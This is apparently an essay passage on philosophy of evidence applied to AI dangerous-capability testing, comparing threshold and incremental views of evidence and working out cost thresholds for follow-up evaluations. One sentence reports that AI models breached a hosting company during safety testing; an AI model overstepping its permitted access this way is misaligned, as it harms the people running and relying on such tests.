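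Roush thinks any remaining inclination to count the second medicine as evidence that David will recover comes from the fact that, if he does, the second medicine will have done it. But the only reason the first medicine won't do it is that the second one blocked it. This seems right. When David takes the second medicine, the probability that it will relieve his symptoms rises from nearly zero to 90%, so his taking it is excellent evidence that it will. It is not evidence for the separate hypothesis that he will be better by noon, which was more probable without it.

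Achinstein replied in *A Challenge to Positive Relevance Theorists* (2004) that Roush's critique fails. Kenna describes Achinstein's two amended versions of the newspaper case. In one, the world is perfect and both newspapers are infallible. In the other, the newspapers are as imperfect as real ones, but the given information includes the claim that each is always accurate. In both versions, the first report settles who owns the tickets, so the second leaves the probability at 999/1000. Achinstein still holds that the second report is evidence.

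Kenna replies that once readers have read the first report, the second is superfluous if they know the papers are infallible, and will make them more confident if they don't. The latter case doesn't really answer Achinstein, whose probabilities are objective. So a counterexample does survive, at least for anyone who feels that a report can be evidence when an infallible source has already settled the matter. But that feeling is easy to explain away, because the *Post* report would have been evidence if it had come first.

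This seems to pose little trouble for the incremental view, since no real source is infallible. The closest equivalent in model testing would be running an automated test twice on a system that always gives the same output for the same input. The second score is certain once the first is known, and few people would count it as a second piece of evidence.

Even if Roush's argument fully succeeds, it would not make the weak positive result from the first stage count as evidence. She defends the claim that evidence must raise the probability of a hypothesis, not that raising it is enough. She notes that anyone who finds the increase insufficient can also require that the hypothesis end up highly probable. The first-stage result would raise the probability but fail this added requirement.

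### When two positives add up

On the threshold view, two independent positives can together be evidence of the capability even though neither is evidence on its own. In the running example, one positive raises the probability that the model has the capability to only 15.5%, while both together raise it to 62%. If only 1 model in 1,000 had the capability, even three independent positives together wouldn't be evidence, because they would raise the probability to only about 42%. A fourth would raise it to about 87%.

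On the incremental view, every positive result is evidence because it multiplies the odds by nine, so there is no puzzle about how results that seem not to be evidence individually can add up to evidence.

A defender of the threshold view can reply that two results may together be evidence even if neither is evidence alone. Two people may be able to lift a piano that neither could lift alone, and it doesn't follow that each lifted it a little by himself. In a 1983 passage that Logins quotes, Achinstein allows that a new fact may be evidence only in combination with earlier information. The defender can also say that the threshold view doesn't require evaluators to discard the first result. They should keep it as background information, so that the probability before the second positive is 15.5% rather than 2%.

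That is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the same passage causes another problem. Achinstein says there that to increase the evidence for a hypothesis, one must already have some evidence for it. The first two positives therefore raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 2% to 62% without increasing the evidence for it, since there was no evidence to increase before either one. Only a third positive, which would raise the probability to about 94%, could increase the evidence. This is a strange way to describe three results from equally good tests. Logins's suggestion that a hypothesis can become more supported before it is supported would avoid the problem, but Achinstein appears to reject it.

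The incremental view has an accumulation problem of its own, which Salmon takes from Carnap. Ten people are playing in a chess tournament and each is equally likely to win:

| | Local players | Players from out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Half of the players are men, so the probability that a man wins is 1/2. It rises to 3/5 if the winner is local, and also to 3/5 if the winner is a junior, but it falls to 1/3 if the winner is a local junior. Two scientists could therefore each find evidence that supports the hypothesis that a man wins, even though their combined findings count against it.

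This can't happen with the two positives in the running example. Their errors are independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply, and the product of two ratios above one is also above one. It could happen with results that interact. A high score on a set of hacking tasks might be a sign of skill, and so might finishing the tasks quickly, but a model that gets a high score almost at once may well have memorised the answers. Someone who adds up pieces of evidence without asking how they are related can be wrong about whether together they raise or lower the probability.

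### A step function

Kenna thinks gradual accumulation shows that Achinstein's account is wrong to impose a discontinuous structure on a continuous concept. He borrows a graph from the philosopher Steve Gimbel, with the probability of a hypothesis on the horizontal axis and the reasonableness of believing it on the vertical axis. Gimbel suggests that on Achinstein's view the graph is a step function, which jumps at certain probabilities and is flat between them. Before the first jump, there may be no grounds for any degree of belief. In the running example, probabilities of 2% and 15.5% are both on the lowest step, and 62% is past the first jump.

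For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that astronomers gave Newton's theory a probability of 99%, and that the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit lowered it to 90%. The theory might still be on the same step as before. By Achinstein's standard, the drift wouldn't be evidence against the theory, because the probability that the theory was false would be only 10%. But the drift did give astronomers a reason to be less confident, and Kenna doubts that Achinstein can account for this.

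A defender could reply that the steps describe belief, not confidence. Astronomers went on believing Newton's theory, and perhaps they were right to until something better came along. This would be a good reply if Achinstein's claims were only about belief, but in passages that Logins quotes, he also says that below the threshold a hypothesis has no firmness and that he has no confidence in it whatever. That is hard to accept. If the probability that a model is dangerous rose from 2% to 15.5%, an insurer covering the losses it might cause would have good reason to charge nearly eight times as much. Someone who had no confidence at either probability that the model was dangerous would have no reason to pay more.

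Kenna's argument from exploratory research is less convincing. A funder who has seen a small study needs a reason to pay for a larger one, but Achinstein could say that the reason doesn't have to be evidence that the hypothesis is true. The case of Mercury supports Kenna better because it concerns how far to trust a theory, not which project to fund.

### What the incremental view lets in

The most familiar complaint about the incremental view is that it makes almost everything evidence for something. On this view, a fact is evidence for either H or not-H unless it is exactly as likely if H is true as if H is false, and exact equality is rare. For example, if models with a dangerous capability tend to be even slightly more expensive to use, a high price is evidence that a model has the capability.

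Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a red shirt fits the second statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology*, the most popular view is that the shirt is evidence that all ravens are black, but evidence so slight that people mistake it for none. Kenna accepts this permissiveness as an unavoidable feature of the concept of evidence. That seems tolerable as long as there is some way to measure how strong a piece of evidence is. Otherwise, calling something evidence would tell people almost nothing.

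Salmon points out a less familiar drawback, which is that evidence for a hypothesis need not be evidence for what follows from it. In the chess tournament, the news that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 1/2 to 3/5, and likewise for a senior. But it lowers the probability that the winner was at least one of these from 7/10 to 3/5. All the women from out of town are also seniors, so the news makes it more likely that both descriptions are true and less likely that only one is. Salmon adapts a medical version from Carnap, in which a researcher's finding confirms that Jones has viral pneumonia and also that he has bacterial pneumonia, but disconfirms that he has pneumonia.

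If a hypothesis is highly probable, anything it entails is at least as probable. But evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without raising the probability of something it entails. A developer who wants to know whether a model has at least one of several dangerous skills therefore can't collect evidence for each skill and assume it is also evidence that the model has at least one of them.

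### How strong is the evidence?

There are several ways to measure how much a fact supports a hypothesis. *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000) describes the difference measure, which is the posterior minus the prior, as the most standard. The ratio measure divides the posterior by the prior. A third option is the likelihood ratio or its logarithm, which ranks results in the same order. All three give the same answer on whether a fact is evidence for a hypothesis, but they often give different answers on which of two facts is stronger evidence.

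Three independent positives in a row on the model from the running example show this:

| Positive result | Probability before and after | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% to 15.5% | 13.5 points | 7.8 | 9 |
| Second | 15.5% to 62.3% | 46.8 points | 4.0 | 9 |
| Third | 62.3% to 93.7% | 31.4 points | 1.5 | 9 |

The difference measure ranks the second positive as the strongest evidence and the first as the weakest. The ratio measure ranks the first as the strongest and the third as the weakest. The likelihood ratio is the same for all of them, as one would expect of tests with identical error rates.

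Roush runs into the same problem in the newspaper example. The report the reader sees second has less room to raise the probability, so it counts as weaker evidence on the difference measure just because it came second. She takes this as a reason to doubt that the size of the increase measures the strength of evidence, but not to doubt that evidence must increase the probability.

People's judgments about examples sometimes agree with the ratio measure and sometimes with the difference measure. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, discusses two cases from George Schlesinger. In the first, an inspection finds a flaw in a type of aircraft, which raises the probability of a crash on a single flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the second, bad weather raises the risk of death for soldiers on a glider mission from 26% to 27%. Both increases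 are about one percentage point, but the inspection seems far stronger evidence, as the ratio measure implies. Roche then changes the second case so that the weather raises a soldier's risk of death from 1% to 99%. Now the weather seems the stronger evidence. The difference measure agrees, but the ratio is still higher for the inspection, at ten million compared with 99.

The choice of measure also affects Achinstein's case of the destroyed lottery tickets. By the ratio measure, destroying the other tickets supports the claim that John won and the claim that Bill won equally. By the difference measure, it supports John's win far more, because his probability rises by 89 percentage points, from 10% to 99%, and Bill's by less than one. The odds measure gives the same ranking, since John's odds go up 900-fold and Bill's only tenfold. A defender of the incremental view who uses the difference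 or odds measure can agree with Achinstein that the news supports John much more than Bill, and still count it as evidence for Bill.

Fitelson argues for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One of his requirements is that evidence which proves a hypothesis should get the highest possible score. The difference and ratio measures both fail this requirement. If a developer could prove that the model in the running example lacks the capability, the probability of absence would rise from 98% to 100%, a difference of two percentage points and a ratio of 1.02. Both measures would therefore rate this proof of absence as weaker evidence than a single first-stage positive, which only raises the probability that the capability is present. The log-likelihood ratio meets the requirement because the likelihood ratio of a proof is infinite. Fitelson finds that, of the measures philosophers have used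 or defended, only the log-likelihood ratio and its equivalents meet all his conditions.

Roche is not convinced that only one measure of support can be right. He describes two pieces of evidence that each make a hypothesis almost certain. The first has a likelihood ratio of 200,000 and supports a hypothesis that was already 99% probable, while the second has a likelihood ratio of 100,000 and supports one that started at about 5%. The likelihood ratio ranks the first higher, though the second raises the probability far more. Roche suggests, crediting Roush, that the likelihood ratio measures how well a result discriminates between a hypothesis and its negation, while the difference and ratio measures show how much the probability has increased.

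This seems the right way to treat capability tests. If two tests both catch every dangerous model, but one gives false alarms for 10% of harmless models and the other for 5%, the second is better. Its likelihood ratio is 20 rather than 10, whatever the prior. The increase in probability depends on the prior as well as the test. The same first-stage positive that adds 13.5 points when 2% of models have the capability would add about 49 points if 20% did.

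## The view that reasons to investigate are not reasons to believe

Achinstein's view and the incremental view both classify a result by how it affects the probability of a hypothesis. A third position starts from the fact that nobody can test everything, so people have to choose which hypotheses to spend time and money on. It holds that the standards for this choice are separate from the standards for belief.

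The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce discussed these standards under the name "economy of research". Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, turns Peirce's idea into an account of when a hypothesis H is worth pursuing, which means testing it or developing it further. In his simplest model, the work can end in three states: accepting H, rejecting it, or suspending judgement. Leaving costs aside, the expected value of pursuing H is:

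P(H) × Σ [P(state | H) × value of that state if H is true] + P(not-H) × Σ [P(state | not-H) × value of that state if H is false]

Each sum runs over the three states. The formula includes the probability of the hypothesis, the chance of getting an answer, and the value of having it. An improbable hypothesis can therefore deserve a test before a probable one, if the test is likely to show whether the hypothesis is true and the answer is important.

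### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which is roughly believing it, from pursuing it, which is working on it. He wanted to explain how scientists can reasonably leave an established theory for a new one, even though the new one nearly always has less evidence.

Nineteenth-century chemists made the same distinction. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, describes how many of them used John Dalton's atomic theory for decades without accepting it. Edward Frankland said he could not "accept it as true" but would go on using it "as a useful ladder". Jacobus van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory not worth pursuing, comparing it to an investment that barely earned the 4% interest of the day.

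Philip Kitcher objected in 1990 that someone who only wants true beliefs should work on the better-supported theory, because working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. He thought working on the weaker theory makes sense only as part of a division of labour, when others are already working on the stronger one. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory will probably show that it is false, which is worth knowing, and won't lead to more false beliefs. This seems right for capability tests. If a developer fully evaluated all 116 flagged models in the running example, a reliable evaluation would correctly clear 98 of them.

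A more modest objection is that reasons to pursue a hypothesis are just weak reasons to accept it. Nyrup answers with a case from physics. In the late 1980s, physicists tested the idea of a "fifth force" about 1% as strong as gravity, with a range of about 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as refuted, but some continued the experiments. The equipment was already running, so continuing was cheap, and the same measurements could reveal other departures from Newton's law of gravitation. Even if these physicists were now pursuing different hypotheses, they had no particular reason to think any of them true. They knew only that nobody had ruled them out.

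Other philosophers have doubted that there are any standards for pursuit. Imre Lakatos held at one point that scientists may work on a failing research programme as long as they are honest about the risk. Philip Quinn replied with the example of a hunter who has only a 50% chance of killing a tiger she shoots at and knows how dangerous a wounded tiger is. She would do better to hunt rabbits, and being honest about the danger doesn't make hunting the tiger sensible.

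### Bacteria in the stomach

In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless began to investigate whether bacteria caused many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for this work. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that they were right to investigate even while the evidence was against them. He supposes, as an idealisation, that a reasonable person would have given the bacterial theory a probability of about 15%, which is almost exactly the probability that a flagged model in the running example is dangerous.

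Fleisher calls a consideration an "inquisitive reason" if it favours an action because the action is likely to promote successful inquiry. One such reason to work on the bacterial theory was that it was testable, so the work would produce an informative answer either way. Testability was hardly evidence for the theory, though, since most testable theories are false. Another inquisitive reason was that almost nobody was working on the theory, so one more researcher could make a large difference. But this lack of interest was slight evidence against the theory, because it suggested that other researchers had considered it and thought it unlikely.

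That last example is the best argument for distinguishing the two kinds of reason. If reasons to pursue a theory were weak reasons to believe it, the same fact could not count for pursuing it and against believing it. The same can happen with a capability test. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model has a dangerous capability, then finds a bug in the scoring script and becomes only 60% sure. The bug is evidence against the capability, but it also gives the developer a reason to test again.

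Reasons to investigate and reasons to believe overlap, though. Fleisher defines evidence as the incremental view does, and he counts evidence for a theory as one reason to pursue it. He also holds that a researcher has reason to rescue a theory from a premature consensus only if the theory is a "live option". A theory can qualify because there is some evidence for it or because the evidence against it is flawed. Both applied to Marshall and Warren's theory. They had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and the 1954 study had not used silver staining, which makes such bacteria visible.

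A weak positive result therefore differs from testability or low cost as a reason to investigate. It is a reason to investigate because it is a reason to be more confident that the capability is present, though not a reason to conclude that it is.

### Counting windows

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that the rules for investigating can even conflict with the rules for believing. ("Zetetic" comes from a Greek word for seeking or inquiring.) She imagines standing outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore nearly everything else she could learn from the street around her. A standard norm of belief always permits her to believe something if she has excellent evidence for it. She also proposes a norm of inquiry, that someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary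 means to answering it. During that hour, the norm of inquiry forbids her from forming many of the beliefs that the norm of belief permits.

Friedman argues that inquiry, knowledge and belief are governed by a single set of norms, so some familiar norms of belief may have to be given up. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, resists this and regards norms of inquiry as practical. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, David Thorstad goes further and holds that epistemic norms apply only to belief, while inquiry is governed by what is rational all things considered. Fleisher partly agrees with Friedman, in that he calls inquisitive reasons epistemic. He describes an archaeologist who chooses a crowded project over a neglected one because the weather there is nicer, and thinks we can fault him as an inquirer even if he doesn't care about the truth.

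For a developer with a flagged model, it matters little which label is right. A more relevant limitation of Friedman's norm is that it applies only to people who already want an answer. If a developer wants to know whether a model is dangerous, and can find out only through a full evaluation, the norm requires that evaluation whether the first-stage test was positive or negative. It doesn't help the developer choose which of 1,000 models to ask about. Steglich-Petersen's *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons* starts instead from having a reason to figure out a question, which gives one a reason to do what figuring it out requires. A weak positive can provide the initial reason by making a question worth asking.

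### Achinstein on Bohr's atom

Achinstein also separates pursuing a theory from believing it. In *How to defend a theory without testing it* (1993), he works out his account of pursuit using Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. According to Nyrup, Achinstein concludes from this case that a scientist can reasonably pursue a theory if they have good reason to ask certain questions and to put certain constraints on the answers, and are justified in believing that the theory provides answers that meet those constraints. Bohr, for example, wanted to explain why atoms emit particular wavelengths of light, and he wanted the explanation to come from the structure of the atom. If only one known theory answers an important question in the right way, Achinstein thinks it may be reasonable to pursue that theory even without independent support or a known way to test it.

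This removes the conflict over what to do, since nobody who accepts Achinstein's definition of evidence has to ignore weak positives.

But Achinstein's conditions don't fully explain why the weak positive matters. A developer has just as good a reason to ask whether an unflagged model is dangerous, and "it has the capability" would answer that question just as well. A positive test adds a high score to explain, which fits Achinstein's account well. It also makes the capability almost eight times as probable, and his conditions give that increase no particular role. Nyrup adds that the conditions concern pursuing a theory for the answers it might give, and leave out investigations meant to show that a hypothesis is false. Most full evaluations of flagged models would show that the model lacks the capability.

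### From the first finding to the next test

Reiss has a more detailed account of what to do after a first finding. He holds that the patterns a hypothesis leads us to expect give it only "direct support", because other hypotheses usually lead us to expect them too. The next step is to list these rivals and look for facts incompatible with them. Facts that eliminate a rival are "indirect support" for the original hypothesis.

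Reiss's main example is the dispute in the 1950s over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The direct support for the claim that it does was that smokers got lung cancer more often. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic factor might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. His hypothesis also had some direct support, because identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than non-identical twins, even when they had grown up apart. Reiss calls a rival hypothesis with direct support "salient". Other researchers then looked for facts that did not fit Fisher's hypothesis. People who smoked more than two packs a day had at least 60 times the risk of non-smokers, and no known genetic factor had such a large effect. Smokers who quit also lowered their risk, which is hard to explain by genes that stay the same for life.

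Some critics suspected that doctors were recording deaths from other diseases as lung cancer. An 11% error in diagnosing tuberculosis would have accounted for the whole recorded increase. In 1955 Alexander Gilliam calculated that if lung cancer had not really become more common, doctors must have misdiagnosed about 3% of cases among people aged 35 to 44 but 59% among people aged 75 or older, a difference too large to be credible.

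The same steps work for a model that gets a high score on a biology quiz, when the hypothesis is that it could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work:

| Rival explanation | What to expect if it is true | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the answers | Its score drops sharply on new questions | A newly written quiz of equal difficulty |
| The quiz or its scoring is faulty | Models known to be weak at biology also score well | Run the quiz on weak models and have experts mark the answers |
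| The model has the knowledge but not the practical skill | It fails at practical tasks | Ask it to find out why a laboratory procedure failed |

A further test helps only if the hypothesis and the rival lead us to expect different results. Asking the same questions again would not help rule out the first rival, because a model that had memorised the answers would pass again. If the developer found the quiz in the model's training data, memorisation would become a salient rival, and a new quiz would be the natural next step. Under the third rival, unlike the others, the model does know the biology, so that rival matters only because the hypothesis is about practical help.

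Reiss avoids probabilities, but the running example shows why elimination works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that memorised answers caused 60 of the 98 false alarms, faulty scoring caused 25, and knowledge without skill caused the other 13. If a new quiz exposed every case of memorisation and all 18 dangerous models passed it, 18 of the remaining 56 models would be dangerous, or 32%. Correcting the scoring would then leave 18 out of 31, or 58%. The probability would have risen from 15.5% to above Achinstein's threshold of one half, although neither follow-up tested for practical skill.

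Each follow-up can have rival explanations too. A score might drop because the new questions were harder, and ruling that out would take yet another test. Reiss stops this regress with practical rules. Scientists may rely on each other's results unless they have a specific reason to doubt them. Large effects and results that rest on few assumptions need less checking. People should also weigh the burden of more checking against the risk of being wrong, and may reject a rival explanation more readily when the decision seriously affects people's welfare.

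Reiss grades warrant by how many rivals investigators have eliminated, from "weak" (some of them) to "proof" (all the relevant ones), with salient rivals counting for more. This measure is rough because it counts rivals equally unless one is salient. In the example, ruling out memorisation removes 60 false alarms, while ruling out knowledge without skill removes only 13. A developer that can estimate how often each rival occurs should use those estimates to decide what to test first. If it can't, using Reiss's list is still much better than repeating the original quiz.

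### More than one use for evidence

Fennell and Cartwright explain why a single definition of evidence may not suit every stage of this process. They find three senses of evidence in Roush's book, each with a different use.

The first use is to decide which facts to look for and which experiments to run. This requires knowing whether a possible result would bear on the hypothesis before knowing the result. The second is to provide grounds for knowledge, which requires the evidence to be true, or at least probable.

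The third use, which they call leverage, is to work out the probability of a hypothesis from what is known about the evidence. Suppose a developer knew the first-stage test's error rates but not how common the capability was. If 11.6% of its models tested positive, it could solve 0.116 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) and find that p is 2%. The developer would then know how many models are dangerous, even though no single positive gives a good reason to believe that a particular model is. When the capability is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 11%, the same share of positives would mean that only about 0.8% of models had the capability.

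Brown (2015) makes a broader argument of this kind in *The Functional Complexity of Scientific Evidence*. He objects that philosophers usually give evidence only one function, supporting hypotheses, and treat support as a timeless relation. His alternative follows an inquiry from a first puzzle to its resolution. Early observations help people state the problem and suggest hypotheses. Later observations help refine or eliminate those hypotheses, and experiments then test those that remain. People may discard some of the early facts along the way.

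In Brown's terms, a first-stage positive plays its role near the start of an inquiry, by giving the evaluators a problem to solve, namely why this model scored so high. Neither Achinstein's definition nor the incremental view describes that role. But guiding inquiry can't be all there is to being evidence. If a developer chose models for full evaluation by drawing lots, the draw would direct its inquiry without being a sign of anything. Brown can answer that evidence has to guide inquiry well, by providing information about the situation under investigation. For a test result, having a likelihood ratio above one is a good part of meeting that requirement.

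### What a weak result adds when the stakes are high

People often investigate possibilities for which they have no evidence. Goldberg's *On the epistemic significance of practical reasons to inquire* considers practical reasons for collecting more evidence or double-checking an answer. An engineer may inspect a bridge because a collapse would kill people, even with no sign that it is weak. If high stakes are enough to justify a full evaluation, a positive result from the first stage may seem to add nothing.

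In Nyrup's formula, the stakes determine how valuable it is to end up with the right answer, and the positive result changes P(H). The formula multiplies the two, so neither can replace the other. The stakes are the same for every model in the class, so they can't explain why a developer should evaluate a flagged model before an unflagged one.

In the running example, the developer would find 18 dangerous models by fully evaluating the 116 flagged ones. If it fully evaluated 116 models chosen at random instead, it would expect to find two or three. It would need about 900 random evaluations to expect to find 18.

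The objection does hold at the extremes. If the danger were so great that every model deserved a full evaluation, a positive result would not affect whether to run one, though it could still affect which models went first and what the evaluators looked for. If a full evaluation cost more than it could be worth even at 15.5%, a positive result would not justify one. Between these extremes, the result can determine whether to run a full evaluation, and the range in which it does depends on the costs.

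### Is the dispute only about a word?

One way to find out is to drop the word "evidence" and see what disagreement remains. Achinstein and a defender of the incremental view can agree that a positive result raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 2% to 15.5%, that nobody should yet believe it is dangerous, and that it may deserve a closer look. Up to this point, they disagree only about whether to call the result evidence.

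They still disagree about confidence, since Achinstein says he has none in a hypothesis below the threshold. Reiss disagrees with both of them about when a hypothesis is established. However probable it was, he would not call it warranted if nobody had eliminated a rival. His view is closer to the probabilistic views than it sounds, because asking which rivals remain is a way to check a probability. For example, the 62% for a model with two positives is too high if knowledge without practical skill could produce both scores.

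The word "evidence" also has practical effects in rules and reports. Suppose a company tells its staff to record all evidence of dangerous capabilities, and two teams run independent first-stage tests on the same 1,000 models. About 26 models will test positive on both, of which about 16 are dangerous. If each team follows Achinstein's definition and considers only its own test, neither will record any positives, and nobody will notice that the same 26 models were flagged twice. A company that prefers his definition should therefore tell its staff to record results rather than evidence, so that the results can be combined later. If it prefers the incremental view, it should also tell them to record what could have caused each result, so that nobody counts the same flaw twice.

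Reports are harder to fix. By Achinstein's standard, a developer could truthfully report "no evidence" of a dangerous capability for a model that tested negative (which has about a 0.2% chance of having the capability), one that was never tested (about 2%), or one that tested positive (about 15.5%). Most readers would assume that someone had tested the model and found nothing. On the incremental view, the developer could report "evidence of a dangerous capability" for all 116 flagged models, and many readers would wrongly conclude that most of them were dangerous. Either way, the developer should give the result, the test's error rates if it knows them, and the explanations it has ruled out. If there is only room for a phrase, "a weak positive, not yet followed up" would mislead fewer people than "no evidence".

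## When a further test is worth its cost

A weak positive justifies a full evaluation when evaluating the model is cheaper, on average, than either ignoring the result or acting on it straight away. Acting means adding stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The comparison depends on the probability p that the model has the capability, and on three costs:

- L is the loss from missing a real capability.
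- C is the cost of safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.
- k is the cost of a full evaluation, including staff time and delay.

L is the extra loss compared with having put safeguards on the dangerous model, so safeguards count as free when the model needs them. Assume for now that the full evaluation is always right. Suppose also that L is 1,000, C is 100 and k is 40, in whatever unit the developer likes. The expected costs are then:

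| Choice | Expected cost | Untested model (2%) | Flagged model (15.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | pL | 20 | 155 |
| Add safeguards at once | (1 − p)C | 98 | 84 |
| Evaluate, then decide | k | 40 | 40 |

Evaluating is better than doing nothing when k is less than pL, or equivalently when p is above the testing threshold, k/L. Evaluating is better than adding safeguards at once when k is less than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is below 1 − k/C. With these values, a full evaluation is the best choice when p is between 4% and 60%. The weak positive raises p from below this range to inside it, so the right decision changes from doing nothing to evaluating, even though the model is still probably harmless.

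One half appears in neither formula. If no evaluation were available, the developer should add safeguards when (1 − p)C is less than pL, or when p is above C/(L + C). This threshold is one half only if L and C are equal. Here it is about 9%, so the developer should add safeguards to the flagged model even while believing that it probably doesn't need them.

The two ends of the range meet when k equals LC/(L + C), about 91 in this example. Above that cost, the evaluation isn't worth running at any probability.

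The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this kind of range for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It runs from a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, to a "test-treatment" threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing. The idea is older. In 1884, according to Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025), Peirce calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts by weighing the gain from correct predictions against the loss from false ones. He left out cases where a tornado is so likely that people should take precautions anyway, so he had no equivalent of the test-treatment threshold.

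### What each policy costs

A developer with 1,000 models can compare whole policies in the same way. These figures leave out the cost of the first-stage test itself:

| Policy | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 |
| Fully evaluate every model | 40 |
| Add safeguards to every flagged model, without evaluating | 11.80 |
| Fully evaluate every flagged model | 6.64 |

Under the last policy, 116 evaluations cost 4,640 and the two dangerous models that test negative cost another 2,000, for a total of 6,640, or 6.64 per model. Without a first-stage test, the developer's best option is to do nothing, which costs 20 per model. The first-stage test is therefore worth up to 13.36 per model.

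The first-stage test is valuable only because the developer would act differently after a positive than after a negative. Suppose that only 1 model in 1,000 had the capability. A positive would raise the probability to about 0.9%, well below the 4% threshold for acting, so the developer should do nothing after either result. The test would then be worthless, even though a positive would multiply the odds by nine. With this threshold, the test is useless whenever the prior is below about 0.46%.

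At a higher prior, the same test can replace the full evaluation. If 20% of models had the capability, a developer with no first-stage test would fully evaluate all of them. With the test, a positive would raise the probability to 69%, high enough to add safeguards at once, and a negative would lower it to 2.7%, low enough to do nothing. Using the first-stage test instead of the full evaluation would cut the expected cost per model from 40 to 28.

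A developer should pay for a first-stage test only if it can name beforehand a result that would change what it does next.

### Why free information doesn't hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never lower the expected value of a decision if the person deciding responds to it rationally. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on a lot of evidence is a better guide to action than one based on a little, if both are correctly calculated. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of Good's answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

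The proof is short. A developer without test results has to treat all 1,000 models alike. A developer with results can choose one action for the 116 flagged models and another for the other 884. It could still choose the same action for both groups, so having the choice can't make it worse off. Write V(a, e) for the expected value of taking action a after result e, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then:

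Σ (over results) max (over actions) V(a, e) ≥ max (over actions) Σ (over results) V(a, e)

The two sides are equal only if the same action is best after every result. This generalizes the earlier point about changing the decision.

One of the theorem's conditions is that observing something must not change it, and tests of AI models can violate this. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates the condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago. Capability tests can also cause harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A developer should include the expected harm from a test in k, as Böttcher and Felder do for invasive medical tests.

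The developer must also be free to ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value for people who work with a range of probabilities if they are forced to act on it. The same can happen with exact probabilities. Suppose a company's policy requires a full evaluation after every positive result, and only 1 model in 1,000 has the capability. The policy costs about 4.13 per model, mostly for evaluating false alarms, while doing nothing costs 1. The company would be better off without the first-stage test, even if the test were free.

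The value of a further test also depends on how other people react to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that information can reduce welfare because of how others respond when someone acquires it. For example, if hackers learned which model had tested positive, they might try that one first.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which a person does better not to look at the evidence. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step either way. Before looking, they think odd and even are equally likely, so they refuse to pay 60 cents for a bet on either that returns a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so they bet on even and lose. Wherever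 the hand is, a glance leads them to make the losing bet. The example depends on people being unable to tell exactly what their evidence is, which some philosophers think is impossible. It shouldn't be a problem for a developer whose test gives a clearly recorded positive or negative.

### When the full evaluation can be wrong

No real evaluation is always right. Let d be the full evaluation's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, and suppose that the developer follows its verdict. The expected cost of evaluating is now:

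k + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fC

The second term is for dangerous models that the evaluation misses, and the third is for needless safeguards after false alarms. Comparing this total with pL and with (1 − p)C gives the two thresholds that Böttcher and Felder derive for an imperfect medical test:

Lower threshold = (k + fC) ÷ (dL + fC)

Upper threshold = [(1 − f)C − k] ÷ [(1 − f)C + (1 − d)L]

If d is 1 and f is 0, these turn back into k/L and 1 − k/C. With the same costs as before, the range shrinks quickly as the evaluation gets worse:

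| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Range in which evaluating is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4% to 60% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.7% to 37.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 5.5% to 26.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 7.3% to 14.3% |
| 70% | 30% | None |

The upper end of the range falls much faster than the lower end rises because a missed capability is ten times as bad as needless safeguards. An evaluation that might wrongly clear a dangerous model therefore soon becomes worse than adding safeguards immediately. The flagged model, at 15.5%, stays inside the range in the first three rows. In the last two, the developer should skip the evaluation and add the safeguards.

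The relevant error rates are those among flagged models, which may be higher than the overall rates if the two tests share a flaw. Suppose the full evaluation still catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags half of the harmless models that the first test wrongly flagged. The full evaluation is then not worth 40 at any probability of danger. A full evaluation that reuses the first test's questions could easily have error rates like these.

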